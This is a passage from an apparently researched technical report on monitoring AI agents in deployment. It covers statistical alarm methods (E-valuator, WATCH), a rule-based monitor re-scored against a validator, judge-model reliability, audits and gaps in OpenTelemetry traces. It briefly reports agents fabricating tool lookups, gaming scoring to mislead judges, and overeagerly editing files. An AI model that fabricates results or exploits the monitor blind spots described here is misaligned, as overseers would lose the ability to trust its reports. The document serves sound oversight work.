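Among the measures of evidence that satisfy Ville's inequality, this ratio grows fastest on average in failing runs, on a logarithmic scale. In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs with known outcomes:

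1. They split the labelled runs in half. On one half, they train a simple classifier for each step to predict from the scores so far whether the run will succeed.
2. They convert the prediction into evidence by dividing the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of failure.
3. In each successful run of the other half, they record the highest value that the evidence reached.
4. They set the threshold high enough that, even allowing for the limited sample, at most a share $\alpha$ of future successful runs should exceed it.

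An estimated ratio doesn't give exactly fair odds, so a threshold of 20 would no longer guarantee a 5% limit. Setting the threshold on real runs restores the guarantee, except for a small probability $\delta$ that an unlucky sample makes the threshold too low. The number of successful runs needed in the second half is at least

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues give 90% of the total false-alarm allowance to $\alpha$ and 10% to $\delta$. With this split, a 5% limit requires 116 successful runs and a 1% limit requires 765. These figures cover only the half of the data used to set the threshold, so an operator whose agent succeeds half the time would need about 460 labelled runs in total for the 5% limit. With too few runs, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm, which meets the false-alarm limit but makes the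 monitor useless.

A simpler rule, which flags a run whenever a verifier puts its probability of success below 1%, can raise many false alarms even if the verifier's probabilities are perfectly accurate. Suppose the verifier gives 9,900 of 10,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 a 50% chance. About 50 runs in each group will succeed. The rule flags the whole first group, including about half of all successful runs.

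Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general questions, using two tool-calling agents and Claude Sonnet 4 as a step-by-step reasoner. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the probability of success after each tool call, or a model trained to score reasoning steps. They calibrated E-valuator on 20% of each dataset, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits.

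E-valuator stayed within its false-alarm limit on all six datasets. The paper reports detailed figures for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, at a limit of 40%:

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
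| Verifier's score, threshold set on labelled runs | 12% | 36% |

A fourth alternative, which first corrected the verifier's probabilities, also exceeded the limit. The estimated ratio with a purely mathematical threshold went only slightly over 40% here, but it also exceeded its limits on three other datasets. The last row of the table shows that labelled runs are enough to limit false alarms even without the ratio. The ratio improves detection, although part of the gap between 36% and 78% comes from E-valuator's higher false-alarm rate.

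Few operators could accept a 31% false-alarm rate. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, and guaranteeing a limit on false alarms does not make their scores better at identifying failures. With a better verifier, the same procedure would catch more failures at a lower false-alarm limit.

Stopping failing runs early can also save money. On the MATH dataset, at a 30% limit, E-valuator flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. In another comparison on MATH, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. This is a small gain, because skipping a random 16% of the questions would keep about 84% of the accuracy for the same number of tokens. The best result on any dataset was 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens.

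The method also ran with only 100 labelled runs from MATH, but the results varied more. At a success rate of 57%, half of those runs provide about 28 successful ones for setting the threshold. By the formula above, 28 is too few to support a limit below about 15%.

### WATCH

Prinster and colleagues illustrate WATCH with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the training data covered well, the model should keep working. If the hospital sees much older patients than before, the model may fail. The model may also fail if a new microbe makes children severely ill, because the same age then carries a different risk. The first two changes are input shifts, and the microbe causes a concept shift, which is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

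WATCH processes each new case as follows:

1. It measures how strange the case is, for instance by the gap between the model's prediction and the true outcome.
2. It ranks this strangeness among the calibration cases. The share of cases that are at least as strange is the p-value.
3. It bets on whether the next p-value will be high or low. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so no betting strategy can expect to profit.
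4. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches a threshold, such as 100 for a 1% limit.

If WATCH bets on low values, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If its wealth fell almost to zero during months of healthy operation, it would take a long time to recover after a real shift. WATCH therefore places a fifth of its initial stake in bets that cancel each other out, so its wealth never falls below 0.2.

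A second test looks only at the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. For the younger patients, this makes the new cases look normal again, and no alarm follows. The two tests together suggest a cause:

| Input test | Main test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | An input shift the model can adapt to |
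| Change | Alarm | An input shift too large to adapt to |
| No change | Alarm | A concept shift |

If the inputs and their relation to outcomes change at the same time, this scheme would blame the inputs alone.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three datasets of numerical records and on corrupted images. They compared it with a standard betting test that cannot adapt and a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks prediction errors directly. The table gives the average number of cases between a planted concept shift and the alarm, with false alarms limited to 1%.

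| Dataset | WATCH | Standard test | Tracking errors directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 115 | 475–537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603–608 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803–813 |

WATCH detected these shifts no faster than the standard test, but it raised fewer unnecessary alarms. When the medical data shifted towards younger, better-educated patients, the model's predictions became more reliable. The standard test still raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted and did not. On corrupted images of handwritten digits, WATCH averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms, compared with 25.4 for the standard test, but slightly more missed alarms (2.9 versus 2.4).

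A version that regularly renews its bets reduced the delays to between 102 and 156 cases. Its guarantee is weaker, because a false alarm is to be expected over a long enough period, and the method only ensures that the average wait for one is at least 20,000 cases.

The first four versions of the paper contained an error in the main theorem. In the fifth, Prinster and colleagues added the missing assumption that the next case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. They report that Claude Opus 5 helped them find the error. In their three-observation counterexample, a gambler can sometimes expect to gain 8.3% on a bet even though the null hypothesis is true. The shifts in their experiments satisfy the assumption, so those results are still valid. An agent that keeps a memory between runs might not satisfy the assumption, since doing the same tasks in a different order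 could leave it with different memories.

The practical version also reuses one fixed calibration set once it starts to adapt, so the p-values are no longer fully independent. The guarantee then holds exactly only if the calibration set is large enough to represent the original data perfectly.

### Limits of the guarantee

A 5% limit on false alarms means something different in each method. E-valuator's limit applies to each successful run, so a system with 100,000 successful runs a day could produce 5,000 false alarms a day. WATCH's limit applies to the chance of raising any false alarm at all, however long the monitoring lasts.

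E-valuator's limit on false alarms also holds only for the agent, verifier and tasks that produced the calibration runs. If a company replaces any of them, the limit is no longer guaranteed, even if the new agent is better. False alarms could then jump, as Dubey saw after a change of model. A test like WATCH could run alongside E-valuator and warn that the calibration data is out of date, but Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on ordinary prediction models and mention agents only as future work.

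Neither limit applies to missed failures. E-valuator learns from past failures what a failing run's scores look like. If a new kind of failure produces scores with the same distribution as those of successful runs, an alarm with a 5% limit will catch at most 5% of the new failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note that an operator could swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead. That limit would apply only to failures like those in the calibration data.

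### Two worlds with the same scores

An operator who has no labels for recent runs cannot, in general, estimate the new failure rate from the verifier's scores without assuming something about how the data changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that without such an assumption, nobody can determine an arbitrary model's new accuracy, even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data.

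Suppose a verifier marks each run as suspicious or clear. It marked 200 of 1,000 labelled calibration runs as suspicious. After a change, it marks 300 of 1,000 new runs as suspicious, and nobody knows which of the new runs failed.

| | Suspicious runs that failed | Clear runs that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 20% |
| World A | 180 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 25% |
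| World B | 240 of 300 | 160 of 700 | 40% |

In World A, the agent receives more tasks that look suspicious, but a suspicious run is still 60% likely to fail and a clear one 10%. In World B, failures have become more common, but the verifier still marks 60% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones as suspicious. Both worlds produce 300 suspicious runs, so a larger sample of scores would not distinguish them. If the operator assumes neither pattern, the scores are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100%.

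Some estimates can still be useful despite the theorem, because real changes may follow a pattern that a method can exploit. Garg and colleagues propose one method for models that output confidence scores. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate, then uses the share of new cases below that threshold to estimate the new error rate. On natural variations of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

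When the new images showed subgroups absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of a known animal, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 4 to 10 points for familiar subgroups. The method was less reliable on new kinds of cases, which is when an operator most needs an estimate. In the example above, it would estimate a failure rate of 30%, which is wrong in both worlds.

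WATCH avoids the problem because its main test uses the true outcome of each case as it arrives. The input test needs no labels, but it can show only that the inputs have changed, not whether failures have become more common.

### A small supply of fresh labels

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that labeling some of the new data is the straightforward solution, but they call it prohibitively expensive and slow, especially if the data keeps changing. That may be true for a team that wants to retrain a model, but estimating a failure rate takes far fewer labels. If the operator in the example checked the outcomes of 100 randomly chosen new runs, they would find about 25 failures in World A and 40 in World B, with a standard error of less than 5 in each. This would usually be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

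The kind of bet that E-valuator and WATCH use can also be applied to a steady supply of labels. Suppose someone checks ten random runs a day, and the operator wants to know if the failure rate has risen from 20% to 40%. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each success multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the rate has risen to 40%, the evidence reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after about 30 labels on average, or three days. If the rate has stayed at 20%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

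This assumes the bet begins when the failure rate changes. If 100 labels from the healthy period came first, the evidence would typically have shrunk to about 0.0001, and detection would take about 120 more labels. A practical test therefore needs to restart regularly or keep a reserve, as WATCH does.

Fresh labels are much less useful when failures are rare. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in the same way would take about 8,000 labels, or more than two years at ten a day. The operator could label more of the suspicious runs and correct for the uneven sampling, but this helps little if most runs with a new kind of failure don't look suspicious. Even a large random sample will underestimate the failure rate if reviewers mark silent failures as successes.

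## A rule-based monitor re-scored against a better answer key

Every detection rate depends on labels for which runs failed, and those labels can be wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents*, initially reported that a lightweight rule-based monitor cut one model's wrong-answer rate by 23 percentage points. A later version of the study re-scored 33,583 traces with a validator, a program that recomputes the correct tool result for each task. Under the new scoring, the monitor was no better than randomly declining to answer.

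The study is a single-author preprint, and its agents worked mainly with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. Most of the models are several generations old, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. But Gurram released the traces and listed the earlier claims that had to be withdrawn, so readers can see how bad labels made a monitor look better than it was.

### Three layers of rules

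The monitor reads only what the agent has already produced and calls no language model. When it objects to a run, it abstains, which means that it withholds the agent's answer. It has three layers:

1. **Tool errors.** The monitor abstains at the second error, such as a call with a malformed parameter.
2. **Signs of doubt.** It searches the agent's reasoning for words like "unknown" and "cannot". In the version that Gurram ran, this layer only logs what it finds.
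3. **Unsupported numbers.** It abstains if the final answer contains a number that no tool returned.

All this takes about 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own model calls.

Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini on the same 600 tasks with and without the monitor. The model gave wrong answers on 55.8% of tasks without the monitor and 32.8% with it. Abstentions did not count as wrong answers.

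### Compared with declining at random

A monitor that withheld every answer would reduce the share of tasks answered wrongly to zero, so the drop alone doesn't show that a monitor can tell wrong answers from right ones. Gurram's monitor abstained on 201 of the 600 tasks, or 33.5%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered the share from 55.8% to 37.1% (55.8% × 0.665). About 19 of the 23 points therefore came from answering fewer tasks, and only about 4 came from choosing which answers to withhold.

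Random abstention at the same rate is the right comparison because it separates these two effects. A monitor has skill only if the answers it withholds are wrong more often than the average answer. By this test, the two active layers were very different:

| | Tasks | Wrong without the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 600 | 56% |
| Withheld by layer 1 (tool errors) | 139 | 85% |
| Withheld by layer 3 (unsupported numbers) | 62 | 24% |

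Layer 3 did worse than a random choice, partly because its search for numbers also matched list numbering and fragments of dates.

The monitor showed no skill on three smaller open models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it withheld more than half of all answers, which cut the share of wrong answers from 55.3% to 31.3%. Withholding the same number at random would have cut it to 24.7%, so the monitor did worse than chance, even though its result looks better than the one for GPT-4o-mini. Only 29.9% of the answers it let through were right, compared with 44.7% without a monitor, so a user who trusted an answer because the monitor let it through would have been misled.

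### What was wrong with the answer key

These results still depend on the old labels. Most of those labels came from a program that compared the agent's final answer with a stored reference answer. Gurram later found that none of the references contained the actual answer. They only described the task, so a reference for a weather question might name the city but not give a temperature.

The program accepted an answer if it shared any word of more than three letters with the reference. An agent asked about Dubai could therefore invent a temperature and still score as correct by mentioning Dubai. These labels agreed with human labels no better than chance would.

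The benchmark also stored a "gold" sequence of tool calls for each task, meant as the correct solution. In 360 (38%) of the 945 tasks the validator could check, the stored sequence contradicted the query. The first version of the study described the tasks and references as manually verified.

Other benchmarks have similar defects. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined a set of biological data analysis tasks. One task asked for the correlation between gene length and average expression, but the stored solution first filtered out some genes, a step missing from the instructions. An agent that followed the instructions exactly could get a different number and be marked wrong. Human experts had corrected 24 such problems in 17 tasks. Five language models together found 20 of them, but the best single model found 13, so a team that audits its labels this way should use more than one model.

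### The monitor under the new scoring

Gurram's validator checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right parameters, and whether the final answer agrees with the result the correct call returns. It can do this without comparing texts because the simulated tools always return the same result for the same call.

The new scoring changed some results drastically. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 63.4% correct under word matching to 5.6%. It had used no tool in 94% of its runs. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the surrounding software accepted the answer before running the call. So the model appeared to have looked up a fact it had made up.

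To evaluate the monitor, Gurram re-scored the GPT-4o-mini runs on the 475 tasks that the validator could check. Without the monitor, the agent got 331 of them wrong (70%). The monitor abstained on 186 tasks. The unmonitored agent got 100 of those wrong, fewer than the 130 or so expected if the monitor had abstained at random.

Gurram's counts also give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate under each set of labels:

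| Labels | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (600 tasks) | 40% | 26% |
| Validator (475 tasks) | 30% | 60% |

Under the old labels, the monitor had a little skill. Under the new ones, it withheld right answers twice as often as wrong ones.

The comparison is imperfect because it uses two separate sets of runs, and two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini get different labels about 15% of the time. Gurram concludes only that the data do not support a claim that the monitor selects wrong answers. One plausible reason for the poor result is that the monitor lets through runs in which the agent never calls a tool, which the validator always counts as wrong. Such runs produce no tool errors and leave layer 3 nothing to compare the agent's numbers with.

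Layer 1 was the useful part of the monitor, but its usefulness depended on a flaw in the test set-up. The agents could not see which parameters each tool expected, so they made many malformed calls. When Gurram showed them the parameters, most of these errors disappeared and layer 1 reacted to only 2.7% of traces.

The monitor also missed arguments that were valid but wrong, such as a weather request for Manchester instead of London. Gurram planted such errors in 374 runs. Layer 1 reacted to 3.2% of them, and to 3.5% of the same tasks without a planted error. When the altered call ran normally, the agent failed 67% of the tasks it had otherwise solved. A check that compares the city in the call with the city in the query would target this failure directly.

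### People who agree and are wrong

Could human labels have avoided the problem? Three people labelled 100 of Gurram's traces. A common measure of their agreement is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. If failures are so rare that two people would agree on 74% of runs by chance, and they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.16/0.26, or about 0.6.

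Gurram's three annotators had a very high agreement score of 0.877, but they disagreed with the validator on 18 traces. When Gurram compared these traces with the correct tool results, the evidence supported the validator on 16 and neither side on the other two. All three annotators had judged whether an answer fitted the same vague description. Their agreement showed that they applied the same standard, but the standard was wrong, so they made the same mistakes.

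The 16–0 score is only partly independent evidence for the validator. A single adjudicator decided the disputes using the correct tool results, which the validator also relies on, and Gurram had developed the validator's rules while looking at parts of the same data. But a simulated tool's own output is much better evidence of what the tool returned than a reader's impression is.

People also misread instructions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a disagreement between a human annotator and a judge model over whether an agent had edited files while answering a question. The judge model was right, because the annotator had ignored small edits that the written definition covered.

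### Judge models change with the prompt

Judge models are the usual substitute for human labels. Gurram tested 17 combinations of judge model and prompt on the 100 traces, and their kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. Changing only the prompt moved a given judge's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. The 0.72 is probably too high, because Gurram wrote the best prompt after inspecting the sample. A majority vote of three models agreed with the human labels less than GPT-4o-mini alone did.

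The choice of judge can change a study's conclusion. Gurram ran 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without a planted wrong argument, and scored them in four ways:

| Scoring method | Change in error rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Validator | +22.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | +4.6 |
| Vote of three judge models | +2.5 |
| Word matching | −3.2 |

A team using the three-model vote might conclude that a wrong argument does almost no harm, because these judges marked about two-thirds of answers wrong even without a planted error and so found few additional failures. Word matching made the error look slightly helpful, since an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference.

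The best way to use a judge depends on the model too. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a workshop paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, compared five monitoring strategies across five models and two types of task, and found that no strategy was best in every case. Reading the agent's run directly was enough for GPT-5. GPT-4o's AUC (the same measure as AUROC) rose by 0.31 with "blind debate", in which the judge sees other models' arguments about the run but not the run itself.

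More context sometimes made the judges worse, because the agent's reasoning misled them on tasks where the agent had gamed the scoring. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations from Claude Code's classifier for a similar reason. A team that replaces its judge model should therefore retest its prompt and whole monitoring strategy, even if the new model is stronger.

### Correcting the failure rate

A flawed monitor can still give a good estimate of how often the agent fails, provided that someone has measured its error rates. Its flags come from failing runs that it detects and healthy runs that it flags by mistake:

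flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true failure rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models, estimating their error rates from human-labelled cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes it among methods for estimating a failure rate from a judge's verdicts.

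Suppose a monitor flags 8% of runs and has a detection rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which are close to the rates Dubey measured for a real judge. The estimated failure rate is (8 − 5)/(55 − 5) = 6%. Now suppose the detection rate falls to 30% and nobody notices. The agent still fails 6% of the time, but the monitor flags only 6.5% of runs, so the formula with the old rates gives an estimated failure rate of 3%.

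| | True failure rate | Detection rate | Flagged | Formula with old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 6% | 55% | 8.0% | 6% |
| The agent improves | 3% | 55% | 6.5% | 3% |
| The monitor gets worse | 6% | 30% | 6.5% | 3% |

The last two rows look identical to the operator, who can therefore mistake a failing monitor for an improving agent. Changes in the false-alarm rate also affect the result. If that rate rose from 5% to 7% and everything else kept its initial value, the formula would give nearly 10%.

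The operator can tell the two cases apart by testing the monitor on known failures of the kinds the agent now produces. In 40 such runs, a monitor that catches 55% of failures should flag about 22, and one that catches 30% should flag about 12, a difference of roughly three standard errors.

The formula also magnifies errors when the monitor is weak, because it divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A 1-point error in the flagged rate shifts the estimate by 2 points if that difference is 50 points, and by 10 points if it is 10. If the flagged rate falls below the assumed false-alarm rate, the estimate is negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes is meaningless.

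*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can fail badly when someone reuses old error rates. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's, so one set of rates could not fit both.

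Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the human labels and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, though by about 14 points. Like an alarm threshold, the correction therefore needs fresh labelled runs whenever the agent changes.

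Correction cannot help when a monitor never raises an alarm, because with a flagged rate of zero, the formula gives zero or less whatever the error rates are. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in the company preprint *Catching One in Five*. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human review confirmed 23 defects.

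The judge model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of those conversations failed the gate. Nobody had connected the gate to the judge's scores, so it reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. The test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so ordinary customers would probably meet fewer defects, but the gate would not have used the judge's scores in their conversations either.

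### Auditing the runs without alarms

To measure a detection rate in real use, someone has to look for failures among the runs the monitor did not flag. Suppose a reviewer reads $n$ of them, chosen at random, and finds no failures. If the true share of failures among unflagged runs is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$ of about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect.

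Finding no missed failures in a sample of 300 unflagged runs rules out a missed-failure rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 reviews that find no missed failures, or 500 hours at five minutes each. In a system with 99,000 unflagged runs a day, a rate of 1 in 2,000 would still mean about 50 missed failures a day.

Audits take much less work when the monitor misses a lot. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports a manual check of 29 conversation turns that automatic detectors had passed. The check found mistreatment in 4 of them (13.8%, interval 5.5% to 30.6%). The turns were the first 29 in a file, not a random sample, but even this small check showed that the detectors were missing cases.

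Reviewers can save effort by sampling some groups of runs more heavily than others. For each of three judges, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* had a person check four flagged runs, three unflagged ones and three borderline ones, then weighted the results by group size. Without the weights, the borderline runs would count for far more than their share of all runs.

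Suppose 5,000 of the 99,000 unflagged runs came close to triggering an alarm. A reviewer reads 300 of these and finds 3 failures, which suggests about 50 missed failures among the borderline runs. The reviewer then reads 300 of the other 94,000 and finds none. By the rule of three, that group could still contain up to 940 failures, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the runs that looked healthy.

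The rule of three also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One found defects in 15. The other found defects in 9, including 8 of those 15, and so missed nearly half of what the first had found. If reviewers recognise only half of all failures, ruling out a rate of 1 in 2,000 takes 12,000 clean reviews instead of 6,000. Veterinary researchers face the same problem when they have to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease. The methods in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all allow for tests that miss some infected animals.

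No number of clean reviews can set a limit on failures that leave no evidence in the trace.

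## What the record of an agent's run leaves out

A trace contains evidence of a failure only if the agent's software records it. A growing number of tools follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export for Claude-based agents in October 2026. By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the content of messages and tool calls, and some failures are visible only in that content.

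### Traces, spans and fields

An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans. Each span describes one operation, such as a model call, with its start time, end time and a set of named fields. Spans nest, so the span for a whole run contains the spans for its model calls and tool calls. Tracing tools already had standard spans for web requests and database queries, but Greptime (2026) points out that they had none for running an agent.

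OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each field a requirement level. These are the main ones:

| Level | Model call | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider | Type of operation |
| Required in some cases | Error type, requested model, conversation ID | Error type |
| Recommended | Responding model, temperature, token counts, reason for stopping | Tool name, description, call ID |
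| Opt-in | Instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions | Arguments, result |

Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions should record the opt-in fields only if the user switches them on. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts and replies as long as users could turn this off.

Whole operations can be missing too. Tools often run inside an application's own code, where automatic instrumentation may not reach them, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those spans by hand. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) notes that a gateway, a server that passes requests on to models, captures only the traffic that goes through it and misses tools that the agent runs locally. (Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway.) According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation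 with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), instrumenting each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry is testing whether AI agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the result.

A gap in a trace is therefore ambiguous. If a trace has no tool span, the agent may have called no tool, or it may have called a tool that nobody instrumented. The error field appears only when an operation fails, so its absence can mean that the operation succeeded or that the software doesn't record errors. Wu's diagnosis program ran into the same ambiguity when it treated empty output as normal. An operator can check each tool by making it fail on purpose and looking for the error in the trace.

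The conventions are unfinished. Their official status is "Development". Wang reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there as of 21 August. Software that used version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep its old format unless the user selects the new one, so two parts of one system may describe the same operation differently.

Vendors also use their own names. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a monitoring company, labels model calls "gen_ai.request", which is not in OpenTelemetry's list of operations. A monitoring rule written for one label may match nothing under the other and never raise an alarm. Wang advises teams to pin the version they use and test which fields their software emits.

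### A wrong price that leaves no mark

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent what a water filter costs. The agent calls a price tool and passes on the answer. The correct price is $45, but one day the tool returns $54. These invented records show a healthy run and the failing one:

| Field | Healthy run | Failing run |
|---|---|---|
| First model call, tokens in and out | 640, 22 | 640, 22 |
| Tool name | get_price | get_price |
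| Tool error | None | None |
| Tool duration | 85 ms | 83 ms |
| Second model call, tokens in and out | 671, 14 | 671, 14 |
| Tool result (opt-in) | $45 | $54 |
| Final answer (opt-in) | "It costs $45." | "It costs $54." |

Without the last two rows, the only difference is two milliseconds, which is ordinary variation. Sentry describes a similar case in which a web request succeeds in 4.2 seconds, but during the request the agent picks the wrong tool, receives outdated information and summarises it accurately.

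Even if the record included the price the tool returned, a monitor would need a second source to catch the error, as Dubey noted. But if the customer complained a week later, the recorded price would show where the error came from, even without a second source. If it is $54, the tool was wrong, and if it is $45, the agent misquoted the tool. Calling the tool again can't settle this, because the shop may have corrected or changed the price since.

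If the agent had misquoted a correct price, a program could catch the error just by comparing the final answer with the tool's result, but the default record contains neither the answer nor the result.

### The limit set by the record

The example is a special case of a general limit. A monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the statistical distance between the records of failing runs and those of healthy runs. If $P(r)$ is the share of failing runs that leave the record $r$, and $Q(r)$ is the share of healthy runs that do, then

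$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r |P(r) - Q(r)|$$

The right-hand side is called the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two kinds of run leave the same records equally often, and 1 if they never leave the same record.

To see why the limit holds, suppose a trace shows only whether a tool returned an error and whether the run took many steps:

| Record | Failing runs | Healthy runs | Difference (points) |
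|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 20% | 2% | +18 |
| No error, many steps | 25% | 8% | +17 |
| No error, few steps | 55% | 90% | −35 |

When a monitor flags a type of record, its detection rate rises by the fraction of failing runs that produce that type, and its false-alarm rate rises by the fraction of healthy runs that do. The gap between the two rates is therefore widest when the monitor flags only the types that are more common among failing runs than among healthy ones, which here are the first two. The monitor then catches 45% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the 35-point gap is the distance between the two distributions.

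If the software stops recording the number of steps, the last two rows merge into one that covers 80% of failing runs and 98% of healthy ones, and the distance falls to 18 points. Dropping a field never increases the distance, because it merges records that used to differ, and their positive and negative differences can cancel out.

At a low false-alarm rate, a monitor may fall far short of this limit. To keep false alarms at 1% in the example, the monitor could flag only half of the runs with tool errors. It would then catch 10% of failures, compared with the 36% that the general limit alone would allow.

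Suppose that 30% of failures, like the wrong price, leave records indistinguishable from those of healthy runs. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can flag only 1% of these failures, because it can't tell them apart from healthy runs. Even if it flags all the other failures, it catches only 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 70.3% of the total. Neither a stronger judge model nor a second monitor reading the same record would raise this figure.

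The limit rises if the monitor gets more evidence, for instance by querying the shop's or airline's database in Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs. This in effect gives the monitor a longer record.

Nobody can measure the distance in a real system, because there are far too many possible records. But the gap between any detector's catch rate and its false-alarm rate gives a lower estimate of it. On one set of runs, Dubey's telemetry monitor caught 54% of failures with 17% false alarms, a gap of 37 percentage points. Simple checks with access to the tool results and the final answer caught 96% with no false alarms. Allowing for sampling error, the fuller record must separate the two kinds of run almost completely. The telemetry monitor's smaller gap doesn't prove that the telemetry lacked the evidence, since a better monitor might have achieved a larger gap with the same telemetry.

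Operators can look for blind spots by replaying a healthy run with one tool result changed to a plausible wrong value. If the two traces differ only in normal timing variation, no monitor that reads those traces will catch that fault.

A fuller record never lowers the limit on how well a monitor could perform, but it can make an actual monitor perform worse, as it did with Claude Code's classifier. An operator can therefore store a field for investigations and checks without showing it to every monitor.

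### Keeping only some of the traces

Many operators also save money by storing only a sample of traces. Suppose a system handles 20,000 runs a day, one run in 10,000 fails in a particular way, and the operator stores a random 5% of traces. The failure happens about twice a day, but an example is stored only once every ten days on average. In those ten days, about 20 customers experience the failure. There is about a 5% chance that no example is stored within 30 days. Collecting 20 examples, which is still few for testing a new check, would take about 200 days.

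Keeping more traces of failed runs and fewer of healthy ones would help, but software that chooses at the start of a run can't base its choice on how the run ends. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available for this choice when a model call starts, including the type of operation, the provider and the requested model. An operator could use them to keep more traces from a newly installed model, but they don't show whether a run will fail.

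The alternative is to hold each trace until the run ends and then decide, which engineers call tail sampling. The operator can keep every unusual run, such as one with an error or many steps, and a small random share of the rest. Suppose 500 of the 20,000 runs are unusual, and the operator has room for 1,000 traces:

| Type of run | Runs | Failures | Traces kept | Failures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
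| Unusual | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 19,500 | 195 | 500 | 5 |
| Total | 20,000 | 295 | 1,000 | 105 |

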